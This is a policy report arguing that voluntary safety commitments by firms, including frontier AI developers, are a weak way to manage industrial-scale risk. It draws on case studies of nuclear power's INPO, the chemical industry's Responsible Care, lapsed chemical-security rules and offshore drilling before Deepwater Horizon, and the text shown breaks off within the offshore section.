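# Voluntary safety commitments by firms: why good faith may not be enough to manage industrial risk

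## What voluntary safety commitments are, and the argument against relying on them

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by a firm to take safety measures that no law requires of it. Nuclear operators, chemical makers, oil companies and clothing brands have made such promises. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made them since 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), for example, AI companies promised to have both insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangerous uses, and said they intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling catastrophic risks from its systems, a "voluntary framework". Six companies signed a further accord with President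 Trump on 29 September 2026, which he called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

Critics argue that such promises are an unsound way to control a dangerous technology. The criticism most worth attention applies even if the firms are sincere.

Voluntary commitments differ in who initiates them. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, by Barth, Brau and colleagues, describes three routes in European environmental policy: a firm sets and announces its own target, an industry negotiates a target with the government, or an agency publishes a standard and invites firms to sign up. When firms also write, apply and check their own rules, alone or through an industry body, this is usually called self-regulation. The term is broad. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of consumer protection,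 covers both schemes that an industry runs entirely by itself and schemes in which a government helps to write or enforce the rules.

### Promises, standards, duties and licences

Four questions distinguish these arrangements better than their names do: who writes the rule, who checks compliance, who can change the rule, and what happens when a firm breaks it. A firm that makes a bare promise writes the rule, checks its own compliance, and can change the rule itself. It loses some reputation if it breaks the promise. With a legal duty, a legislature or agency writes the rule, public inspectors check compliance, and the firm cannot change the rule and can be taken to court for breaking it.

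A licence goes further than an ordinary duty, which leaves the state to catch a firm after it has acted. A licensed firm must satisfy the regulator before it acts, and must stop if the regulator revokes the licence. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a 2026 forum post, proposes a similar scheme for AI, with an independent audit before release and a public authority that could block a model that fails. Other proposals are weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one that would require developers to submit a model to a federal centre for evaluation before release, but not to pass. The centre could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline.

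Industry standards can also acquire legal force. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the EU's AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies whose members come mostly from industry. Courts can also give industry practices legal force without a statute. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, so a safety practice that began as a promise and became common can end up as the standard for judging negligence.

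| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The firm, or several firms together | The firm, or an auditor it picks | The firm, when it likes | Bad publicity, perhaps stricter law later |
| Industry standard that law refers to | An industry or standards body | Auditors, regulators or courts | The standards body, within legal limits | A penalty or a lost lawsuit |
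| Legal duty | A legislature or agency | Public inspectors | The legislature or agency | A fine, a prosecution or a court order |
| Licence | A legislature or agency | The regulator, before the activity starts and afterwards | The legislature or agency | The firm loses the right to operate |

Real schemes often don't fit a single row of the table. *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) uses the term "meta-regulation" for deliberate efforts to get firms to write internal rules, a halfway point between promise and duty. In American stockbroking, the industry's own body, FINRA, writes and enforces the rules of conduct. But every brokerage must belong to it, a federal agency must approve its rules, and it can bar a broker from the trade for good. People use "self-regulation" for both this arrangement and voluntary promises, but on the four questions it is much closer to a licence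 than to a promise.

### What makes a risk industrial in scale

A risk is industrial in scale when the harm from an accident or misuse would fall largely on people outside the firm and could exceed what the firm could pay. Nuclear power is the standard example. Most people downwind of a reactor neither own it nor work there, and according to Thomas, the entire private nuclear insurance pool offers policies of only $500 million. A single commercial aircraft is insured for $750 million to $2 billion. Cover for a reactor accident beyond the private limit depends on the state.

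### The argument in six steps

Barth and colleagues assume that firms spend on pollution control only when they expect a net gain. They list lower fuel bills, easier recruitment, customers who pay extra for a green product, and avoided regulation as possible gains. These incentives lead to some safety, but not enough when outsiders bear most of the loss, and the threat of being sued only partly makes up the shortfall. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives two reasons: the victims may never sue, and the firm may not have the money to pay them.

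Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. The average harm is $20 million a year, but the company's own average loss is only $1 million because it can lose no more than it has. A safeguard that removes the risk for $5 million a year would be well worth the cost for the public, but the owners would lose money by paying for it. Even Ball (2025), who argues against a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that any sound regime must make developers bear a meaningful share of the harm they cause to others.

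The second step in the argument is rivalry. Thomas argues that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, and so loses customers and perhaps the investors who fund the next model. Wildeford compares the position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Anthropic's experience fits this account. Its original policy contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing and deploying models if the required safeguards were not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so slowing down alone would mostly leave the company behind. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI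 Safety Risks* that fear of competition law may also deter firms that want to cooperate on safety, even where the benefit is plain.

Third, the firm judges its own compliance and stands to lose from an unfavorable finding. At Google DeepMind, an internal council reviews how the company carries out its safety framework, an arrangement that *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* presents as typical of the industry. Even scrupulous council members have to decide whether an ambiguous test result means that a model has crossed a threshold, the level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards, while their colleagues wait to launch it. Outsiders can rarely check the decision, because the details of training and testing are trade secrets or exist only in employees' heads. An outside auditor helps, but less so if the firm chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor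 may see.

The fourth step is that the firm can also rewrite the promise. Google announced in 2018, after employees protested, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and it withdrew that promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but outsiders have difficulty telling a wise revision from a convenient one. A revision need not involve deceit. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that a member of Anthropic published in a personal capacity, reminds readers that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The essay also concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for something more binding. People who relied on the pause commitment were relying on a promise that the company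 could revise, and a firm is most likely to revise a promise when keeping it has become a burden.

Fifth, a promise does not bind firms that never made it. The OECD notes that a free rider outside the scheme avoids the cost of compliance and still benefits if the scheme keeps formal regulation away. A few outsiders may not matter much when the harm is misleading advertising, but they matter a great deal when one careless developer could turn a technology into a disaster. The OECD therefore treats wide coverage as more critical the more serious the potential harm. Yet an industry may have to weaken its rules to get every firm to sign. National law has limits here too. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier worry that promises "and even regulation" could prove too hard to enforce on every firm, leaving only the responsible ones to comply.

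The last step in the argument is that safeguards against catastrophic risks have to work beforehand. Societies have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Wildeford's example is the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led directly to the state's first dam safety law. Societies can learn this way if a disaster leaves survivors with the means to rebuild and legislate. Some of the harms that AI developers themselves warn about, such as engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control, might not. Compensation fails in the same cases, because a firm has nothing to offer after a catastrophe that compares to refunding customers for an ordinary product. Thomas expects developers to discount the prospect of lawsuits over a catastrophe, since they could not pay the damages anyway.

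### Why sincerity does not settle the matter

This argument applies even if honest people run every company, because outsiders would still bear most of the harm, rivals would still gain from one firm's restraint, and bankrupt firms would still be unable to pay. The third step comes closest to an accusation, but its objection is that firms judge matters in which they have a stake, and courts do not let even honest judges hear cases about their own property. Thomas overstates the case in writing that competition left Anthropic "no choice" but to abandon its safety commitments, since the company could have accepted falling behind. But a system that depends on firms repeatedly making that sacrifice requires more than good faith.

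Even if today's firms are sincere, relying on voluntary commitments is a weak design, because sincerity is hard to see from outside and nothing guarantees that it lasts. Boards replace chief executives, investors change their minds, and new companies enter the market without having promised anything. Competition may even work against sincere firms, if those that keep costly promises lose ground to those that do not. A binding rule that requires what a sincere firm already does costs that firm little apart from paperwork, and protects it from being undercut. Barth and colleagues reached much the same view about pollution long before AI safety frameworks existed. They thought it unrealistic to expect an industry to keep legally non-binding promises once conflicts arose.

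### The case for voluntary arrangements

The defenders' best argument is that companies know more about the risks than regulators do. In Shavell's model, lawsuits fail to produce the right amount of care, but regulation fails too, because the regulator does not know enough about the risk. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell therefore makes the difference in knowledge between public authorities and private parties one of four factors that should decide between liability and regulation. For frontier AI, that difference is large. Ball points out that several laws and proposals defined the models they covered by thresholds set before "reasoning" models appeared, and that many of those thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A company can correct a mistake like that in its own policy within weeks.

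Ball also doubts that a central regulator would get the staff, tools and money it needed. The US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has outdated computer systems and too small a budget, despite support from both parties. A single regulator would also attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, for instance to require that a licensed human review the output. And companies may share sensitive safety information more readily with a neutral private body than with an official who could use it against them. These are serious objections to a central regulator, but they are a weaker defence of relying on promises alone, and Ball does not use them for that purpose. Ball proposes that private bodies, under government authority, certify developers who opt in, and that those developers receive protection from some lawsuits in return.

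Voluntary commitments also give lawmakers a model to copy. Wildeford notes that airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and that those practices later became the foundation of federal aviation rules. A legislature that waits to see which measures work is less likely to write a bad law, and bad laws are hard to fix. Wildeford cites the US statute on environmental review, whose full assessments can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that its drafters would presumably have welcomed. On this view, the 2023 commitments were a first draft of regulation, as their expiry clause suggests. The weakness of this argument is that aviation had decades to turn voluntary practices into law, and Wildeford, though broadly sympathetic to voluntary commitments, doubts that AI will allow as much time.

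There is evidence that self-regulation can work. The OECD drew on 23 cases, including advertising codes, spam controls, toy safety marks and ombudsmen for telephone customers, and found benefits for both businesses and consumers. But it left out areas where self-regulation had failed, most of the cases had not been independently evaluated, and a misleading advertisement does far less harm than a meltdown. Barth and colleagues looked at pollution and found that the flexibility that makes voluntary schemes cheap tends to come with less public scrutiny and lower targets, while the safeguards that would fix this remove much of the flexibility. They also stress that ambitious targets depend on regulatory threat, meaning how likely firms think it is that binding rules will follow if the voluntary ones fail.

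So the disagreement is partly about facts. If the critics are right, we should expect even well-meaning firms to break promises that become expensive to keep. If the defenders are right, we should expect firms to keep some promises under pressure, and the good ones to become law before a disaster forces lawmakers to act. This report checks both predictions against the record, starting with nuclear power and chemicals, two industries that wrote rules for themselves after disasters.

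## Nuclear power and chemicals: two industries that wrote their own rules after disasters, from 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its cooling water and part of the core melted. Before the end of the year, American nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded in 1989 with a set of codes called Responsible Care. In both cases the public blamed a whole industry for one company's accident, and the industry responded by writing its own rules. Scholars often say that self-regulation worked under INPO and fell short under Responsible Care, though neither case is quite that clear.

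### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO is a non-profit company that its members fund and govern. Every company that operates or builds commercial reactors in the United States has belonged to it from the beginning. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) reports that it had 27 members, a yearly budget of $81.6 million and about 360 staff. About a third of the technical staff were on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months, and in 2006 the industry lent more than 600 other people for short assignments. A plant's inspectors therefore include people who run similar plants.

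INPO and the utilities first agree on performance objectives, broad descriptions of a well-run plant that often go beyond federal requirements. Before a visit, the inspection team studies the plant's operating data. On site, it watches people at work and compares what it sees with the objectives. It also judges the plant's safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put nuclear safety first. The team ends by briefing the utility's chief executive. INPO then sends a written report that lists areas for improvement and rates the plant with a single number against INPO's standard of excellence. Later, it checks that the utility has fixed the problems.

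INPO keeps its ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives at an annual conference. The head of a badly rated utility therefore has to face people whose own companies would suffer if that utility had an accident.

If embarrassment doesn't get a utility to respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. By 2007 it had never needed to, but it warned that suspension would make insurance harder to get. That threat comes mostly from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively. Its members have told INPO to share their inspection reports with the insurer, which checks them for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks it would be nearly impossible to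 insure a US plant outside INPO.

### Peach Bottom and the limits of private pressure

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. The two inspect plants separately. INPO keeps each plant's results private but encourages utilities to let NRC staff read them, and it must make sure that utilities report any defect that federal rules require them to report. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO has twice chosen to give the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

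The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why that backing mattered. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, a record kept by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, dates INPO's warning to December 1984, when INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems "longstanding". The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency charged no violation. The NRC did not order the plant to shut until March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

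INPO had diagnosed the trouble more than two years before the regulator acted, which counts in favor of inspection by people who know the work. But the utility still let its operators sleep on duty during that time. Private pressure had failed, and the remedy came from an agency with the legal power to stop the plant.

### How much of INPO's success was voluntary

American nuclear plants performed much better after 1979. In the early 1980s, by INPO's account, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant was producing more than 91 percent, and most plants went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

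Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of this change and treated it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The utilities were hostages because an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owners of the best one. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal statute on nuclear liability, adds to this shared risk by making reactor owners split the bill when damage from one plant's accident exceeds that plant's private insurance. Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities see that they were in effect insuring one another, and that this led them to create INPO without a new statute or presidential order.

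So the founding was voluntary in the sense that no law required it, even if a presidential commission of inquiry was pushing in the same direction. Staying a member was much less so. Rees, as King and Lenox summarize the argument, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which could punish companies that slacked and act as an outside auditor. Rees also pointed out that the industry had few companies and that government regulation reduced the competition between them. A utility with a local monopoly does not lose customers by spending more on safety, so the rivalry that troubles AI developers was weak here. (INPO reports that its members reaffirmed its mission after deregulation made some of them competitors, so the arrangement did not depend on monopoly alone.)

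No one can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no American non-members for comparison. The NRC was also changing over the same years, and owners had their own reasons to avoid shutdowns, since a stopped reactor earns nothing. The industry itself does not give INPO sole credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, lists a strong independent regulator alongside INPO and the utilities' own efforts. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' staff most of the credit.

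INPO also missed problems at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where serious corrosion was found in the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. INPO called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture, which its own inspectors could have noticed. It responded thoroughly, sending recommendations to every US plant, checking that each had carried them out, and adding principles of safety culture to its performance objectives by May 2005.

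INPO still plays a supporting role in the American system. It wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the agency published in May 2026, but the same report places primary responsibility for safety on the company that holds the licence. INPO's record is good evidence that firms can inspect each other honestly and well. But these firms have always had a regulator, so the record is very little evidence that they could do without one.

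### Responsible Care: codes without inspectors

The chemical industry needed to improve its reputation. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash observes that trade associations have policed their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

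The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies signed up to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in the codes in total. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbors, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the safe handling of products by suppliers and customers.

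Almost all of these covered actions a company should take, and none set results it should achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association told members to "move at the pace that's right for them". Its rules allowed it to expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another.

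Some observers doubted the program early on. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, called it far-reaching and sophisticated but identified collective action problems. Someone who served on the program's public advisory panel for seven years concludes in The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that the program could partly achieve what regulation would, but that "partial success" was nowhere near enough. The association abolished the panel in 2000.

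### Did members pollute less?

Unlike researchers studying INPO, King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with a large group of companies that had not joined. They also had public data, because American factories have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

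Adding up pounds would have been misleading, because the list includes both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food coloring. King and Lenox therefore divided the emissions of each chemical by the amount that triggers federal rules on accidental spills. The trigger is one pound for a poison such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant on the gap:

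relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and branch

They standardized the gap and averaged it over each company's plants. A positive score means a company is dirtier than expected for its size and products.

Members were dirtier than other companies when the program began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. Their scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of comparable non-members, which is about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than two. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were getting cleaner too, but signing the codes did not make them improve any faster.

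When King and Lenox used a method that removes all lasting differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. They were more confident that the program had not helped than that it had done harm. They also considered whether members looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more accurately, and whether the program had spurred non-members to improve by drawing critics' attention to them.

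The most detailed criticism came from the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, whose own verdict in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* was harsher. They objected that companies choose whether to join. If those with the hardest clean-up problems joined to get help, a plain comparison of members with non-members would make the program look worse than it was. They also distrusted one of the figures King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size, the ratio of this year's output to last year's, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report it as 0.8, 8 or 80.

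Their own method relies on companies joining as a whole while their plants pollute separately. Suppose officials in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Pressure on a company's other plants can serve as what economists call an instrument, because it affects whether the Louisiana plant is in the program but has no direct effect on what that plant emits. For single-plant companies, the study used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

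In the working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to similar non-member plants. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. The final estimate, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, was that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year.

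This method also rests on a weak assumption, that Dow does not carry techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana. But if companies do share techniques between plants, members should look cleaner than the program made them, so sharing does little to explain away the increase in pollution. Using the number of employees to stand for output is a bigger worry, because a plant that makes more per worker will look dirtier than it is. Even so, two different methods lead to the same conclusion, that the early program did not reduce pollution. One possible reason for the increase is King and Lenox's earlier suggestion that membership works as a "smoke screen" and a kind of insurance. If outsiders cannot tell good members from bad, a bad one gets the credit of belonging and feels less pressure to improve.

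### Accidents are a different story

The best evidence for Responsible Care comes from the same two economists. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a drop of 69.3 percent. A second method, which pairs members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They estimated that even this smaller reduction saved $180 million a year.

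Critics of self-regulation seldom discuss this result, but they should, because accidents are closer than routine emissions to the industrial-scale risks at issue here. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since one estimate is more than four times the other, but its direction makes sense. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and may kill its own staff, so the company has a strong reason to prevent one if it learns how, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. Sharing good practice seems to help where companies already want the result, so it remains unclear how they would handle the risk of a rare accident that would mostly harm other people.

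### Adding outside auditors

The program these studies measured no longer exists in that form. When Lenox presented the findings again in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that from 2005 every member had to hire an accredited auditing firm to inspect its headquarters and plants. The first round was due by the end of 2007, and members needed a new certificate every three years.

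They also give a reason for the overhaul. In 1988, laws and regulations covered 13 percent of what Responsible Care asked of companies, and by 2002 they covered 75 percent. Defenders of voluntary commitments say good practice should turn into law in this way, but the figures do not show whether the codes helped to bring the laws about or the laws would have come anyway.

The new auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but they did not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

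Two studies measured the effect by comparing the change in members' plants after 2005 with the change in other chemical plants over the same period, so that anything affecting the whole industry would cancel out. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the final version of their study, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

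Audits of this kind sometimes help. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the industry modeled its certificate, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. But the results for Responsible Care suggest that outside checks alone are not enough. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that successful programs share not only impartial evaluation but also a source of outside discipline, such as pressure groups or the threat of government regulation.

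### When binding security rules lapsed

In chemical security, the United States has gone the other way, from binding rules to voluntary measures. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which date from 2007, required high-risk plants to write security plans, admit federal inspectors and have the government check their staff for links to terrorism. Congress had to renew the program periodically. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a senator's objection kept the bill from consideration, and the program expired on 28 July 2023.

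Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* quotes two chemical trade associations that wanted the standards renewed. One of them, the American Chemistry Council, which owns Responsible Care, cited a government finding that plants had increased their security measures by almost 60 percent under the federal standards.

Four months later, Murray (2023), the official in charge of chemical security at the responsible agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the effects of the lapse in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. Before it, CISA had been inspecting 160 sites a month, finding security gaps at more than a third of them, and checking 9,000 names a month against the terrorist watchlist. Murray wrote that the agency no longer had an accurate picture of where the dangerous chemicals were, and estimated that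 at least 200 new sites had acquired them since the lapse. CISA still offered advice and visits to any plant that asked, through a voluntary program called ChemLock, but Murray described this as "in no way a replacement".

Murray was arguing for the agency's own program, and these figures measure lost oversight, not attacks. The watchlist checks had identified only a little over ten people with possible terrorist ties in all their years. The loss of inspections is harder to dismiss, because at the old rate CISA would have made about 6,400 more by December 2026, and in more than 2,000 of them inspectors would have found a gap that had to be fixed.

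The rules have not come back. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published by Congress's audit office on 8 September 2026, puts the number of people who live or work near a high-risk plant at 89 million. Plant owners told the auditors that losing the watchlist checks was their biggest problem. Good faith cannot solve it, because private companies have no access to the list. As of May 2026, CISA was still exploring whether its remaining powers would let it offer the checks again, and GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security find a way. CISA's staff for chemical work fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so the voluntary help is shrinking too.

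### What differed between INPO and Responsible Care

Utilities had far more to lose by defying INPO than chemical companies had by defying the codes. A utility risked its insurance, and the NRC could close its plant. The penalty for a chemical company was possible expulsion from a trade association, to which about nine in ten chemical companies in King and Lenox's data did not belong.

The two bodies also had different jobs. INPO does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power, on the grounds that this would damage its credibility. The chemical association began as a way to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it kept that role when it took on Responsible Care. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their shared reputation, which an association can defend by working on public opinion without reducing pollution. Public relations could do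 little to protect INPO's members from damage to a reactor core.

Unlike Responsible Care, INPO had informed readers with power over the plant, first the insurer and, when things got bad enough, the NRC. Openness does not explain the difference, since INPO's ratings are secret and anyone can look up a chemical plant's emissions. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and the later evidence mostly supports this. At Peach Bottom, good inspectors without the power to close the plant could not get it fixed. Certification gave Responsible Care outside auditors, but they had no targets to enforce.

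Two industries are too few to separate these causes with confidence, particularly because nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition. But an industry that copies INPO, as a presidential commission later proposed for offshore drilling, will probably need a regulator and an insurer as well as inspectors.

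## Offshore drilling and garment factories: self-policing and hired inspectors, 1990s to 2020s

Offshore drilling had no equivalent of INPO. For almost two decades, the US government relied on a voluntary safety practice that the oil industry had written.

The practice came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbyist and main writer of technical standards. After explosions on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a "safety case" from each operator, a document that identifies an installation's hazards and shows how the company controls them. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated drilling in American federal waters, was also considering reforms. According to the official account quoted in *API is "Compromised" Says Deepwater Report* (Rowell, 2011), API asked MMS in late 1991 to wait while API developed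 a standard, MMS agreed and joined API's committee, and API published Recommended Practice 75 in May 1993.

Under Recommended Practice 75, each company builds a system for finding and controlling its own hazards, whereas traditional safety rules specify equipment and procedures. Minerals Management Service (2006) lists 12 elements of such a system, including hazards analysis, written operating procedures, and "management of change", which means working out the consequences before altering equipment or replacing key staff. The first edition of Recommended Practice 75 did not cover drilling rigs.

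The Minerals Management Service (MMS) encouraged companies to adopt the practice but did not require it. According to the industry, agency officials said at a 2003 meeting that they saw no need for a mandate because the voluntary approach was working well. By 2006 the agency was asking for comments on a possible rule. In June 2009, its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf* proposed making four elements compulsory: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and mechanical integrity (the upkeep of critical equipment).

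### The industry's objections

The Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) replied on behalf of the producers that did nearly all the oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico's federal waters. They pointed out that the rate of recorded injuries had fallen from 3.39 in 1996 to 0.64 in 2008, and that oil and gas workers were hurt less often than workers in other mining and in construction. They had also surveyed winners and finalists of the government's safety awards. These companies had widely different safety plans and credited their success to committed managers and to workers who felt the plan was theirs. The two groups argued that a mandate would turn such plans into paperwork and penalize companies that performed well without changing how the others behaved.

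MMS had based its proposal partly on 33 accident investigations. In 14 of them, the crew had lost control of the well, so that oil or gas flowed where it should not. The industry groups said they could not see how a mandatory system would have changed the outcome, and that well control was already "a vital and highly scrutinized activity". They also wanted mobile drilling rigs left out of the rule, because oil companies hire these rigs rather than run them.

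BP sent its own letter, in which its vice president for production in the Gulf wrote that the voluntary programs "have been and continue to be very successful" (Morrison, 2009). BP proposed wording for a short rule requiring each operator to have a program based on Recommended Practice 75, and it was willing to let inspectors read its audits on request. But it opposed a fixed schedule for audits, and it did not want to notify MMS before each one or submit a report within 30 days afterwards.

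Nothing in these letters suggests bad faith, and the worry about paperwork was reasonable. Seven months later, on 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a hired mobile rig. The blowout killed eleven men and caused the largest oil spill ever in US waters.

### Why the injury figures misled

President Obama appointed the national Oil Spill Commission to investigate. Its chapter on the industry, *Changing Business as Usual*, explains why a good injury record was a poor guide to the danger. Injury rates measure occupational safety, such as how often workers slip or strain their backs. A blowout is a failure of process safety, which depends on well design, maintenance and testing. A company can neglect process safety while greatly improving occupational safety.

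BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, yet in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP's managers had not distinguished between personal safety, which injury rates measure, and process safety, which means preventing explosions and major leaks. The rest of the industry made the same mistake in 2009, when it offered falling injury rates as proof that voluntary programs worked. Between 1996 and 2009, companies in the Gulf of Mexico had reported 79 accidents in which they lost control of a well.

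The commission found no sign that anyone had knowingly put the rig at risk. Officials at BP and its contractors made a series of decisions that saved time and money "without full appreciation of the associated risks". Halliburton, which supplied the cement for the well, let the job go ahead although the mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. In a survey on the rig a few weeks earlier, 46 percent of the crew said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Oberon Houston, an engineer who had left BP after working on one of its North Sea platforms, told the commission that nobody there was ever asked to cut corners, but that the focus on costs often led people to do so. These findings fit the argument against relying on good faith, since each decision looked reasonable to the people who made it and most of the decisions saved money.

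From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission attributed the gap to different cultures and regulatory systems. A comparison between regions cannot isolate the effect of one rule, but it is evidence against the idea that the work itself made the deaths unavoidable. Many Gulf operators already knew how to run management systems because they had to use them in the North Sea and Canada.

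### A lobbyist that writes safety standards

The commission was especially critical of API's double role as lobbyist and standard-setter. API regularly resisted rules that would make drilling safer but more expensive, and it had led the effort to keep safety management voluntary. Industry representatives told the commission that API's safety standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet.

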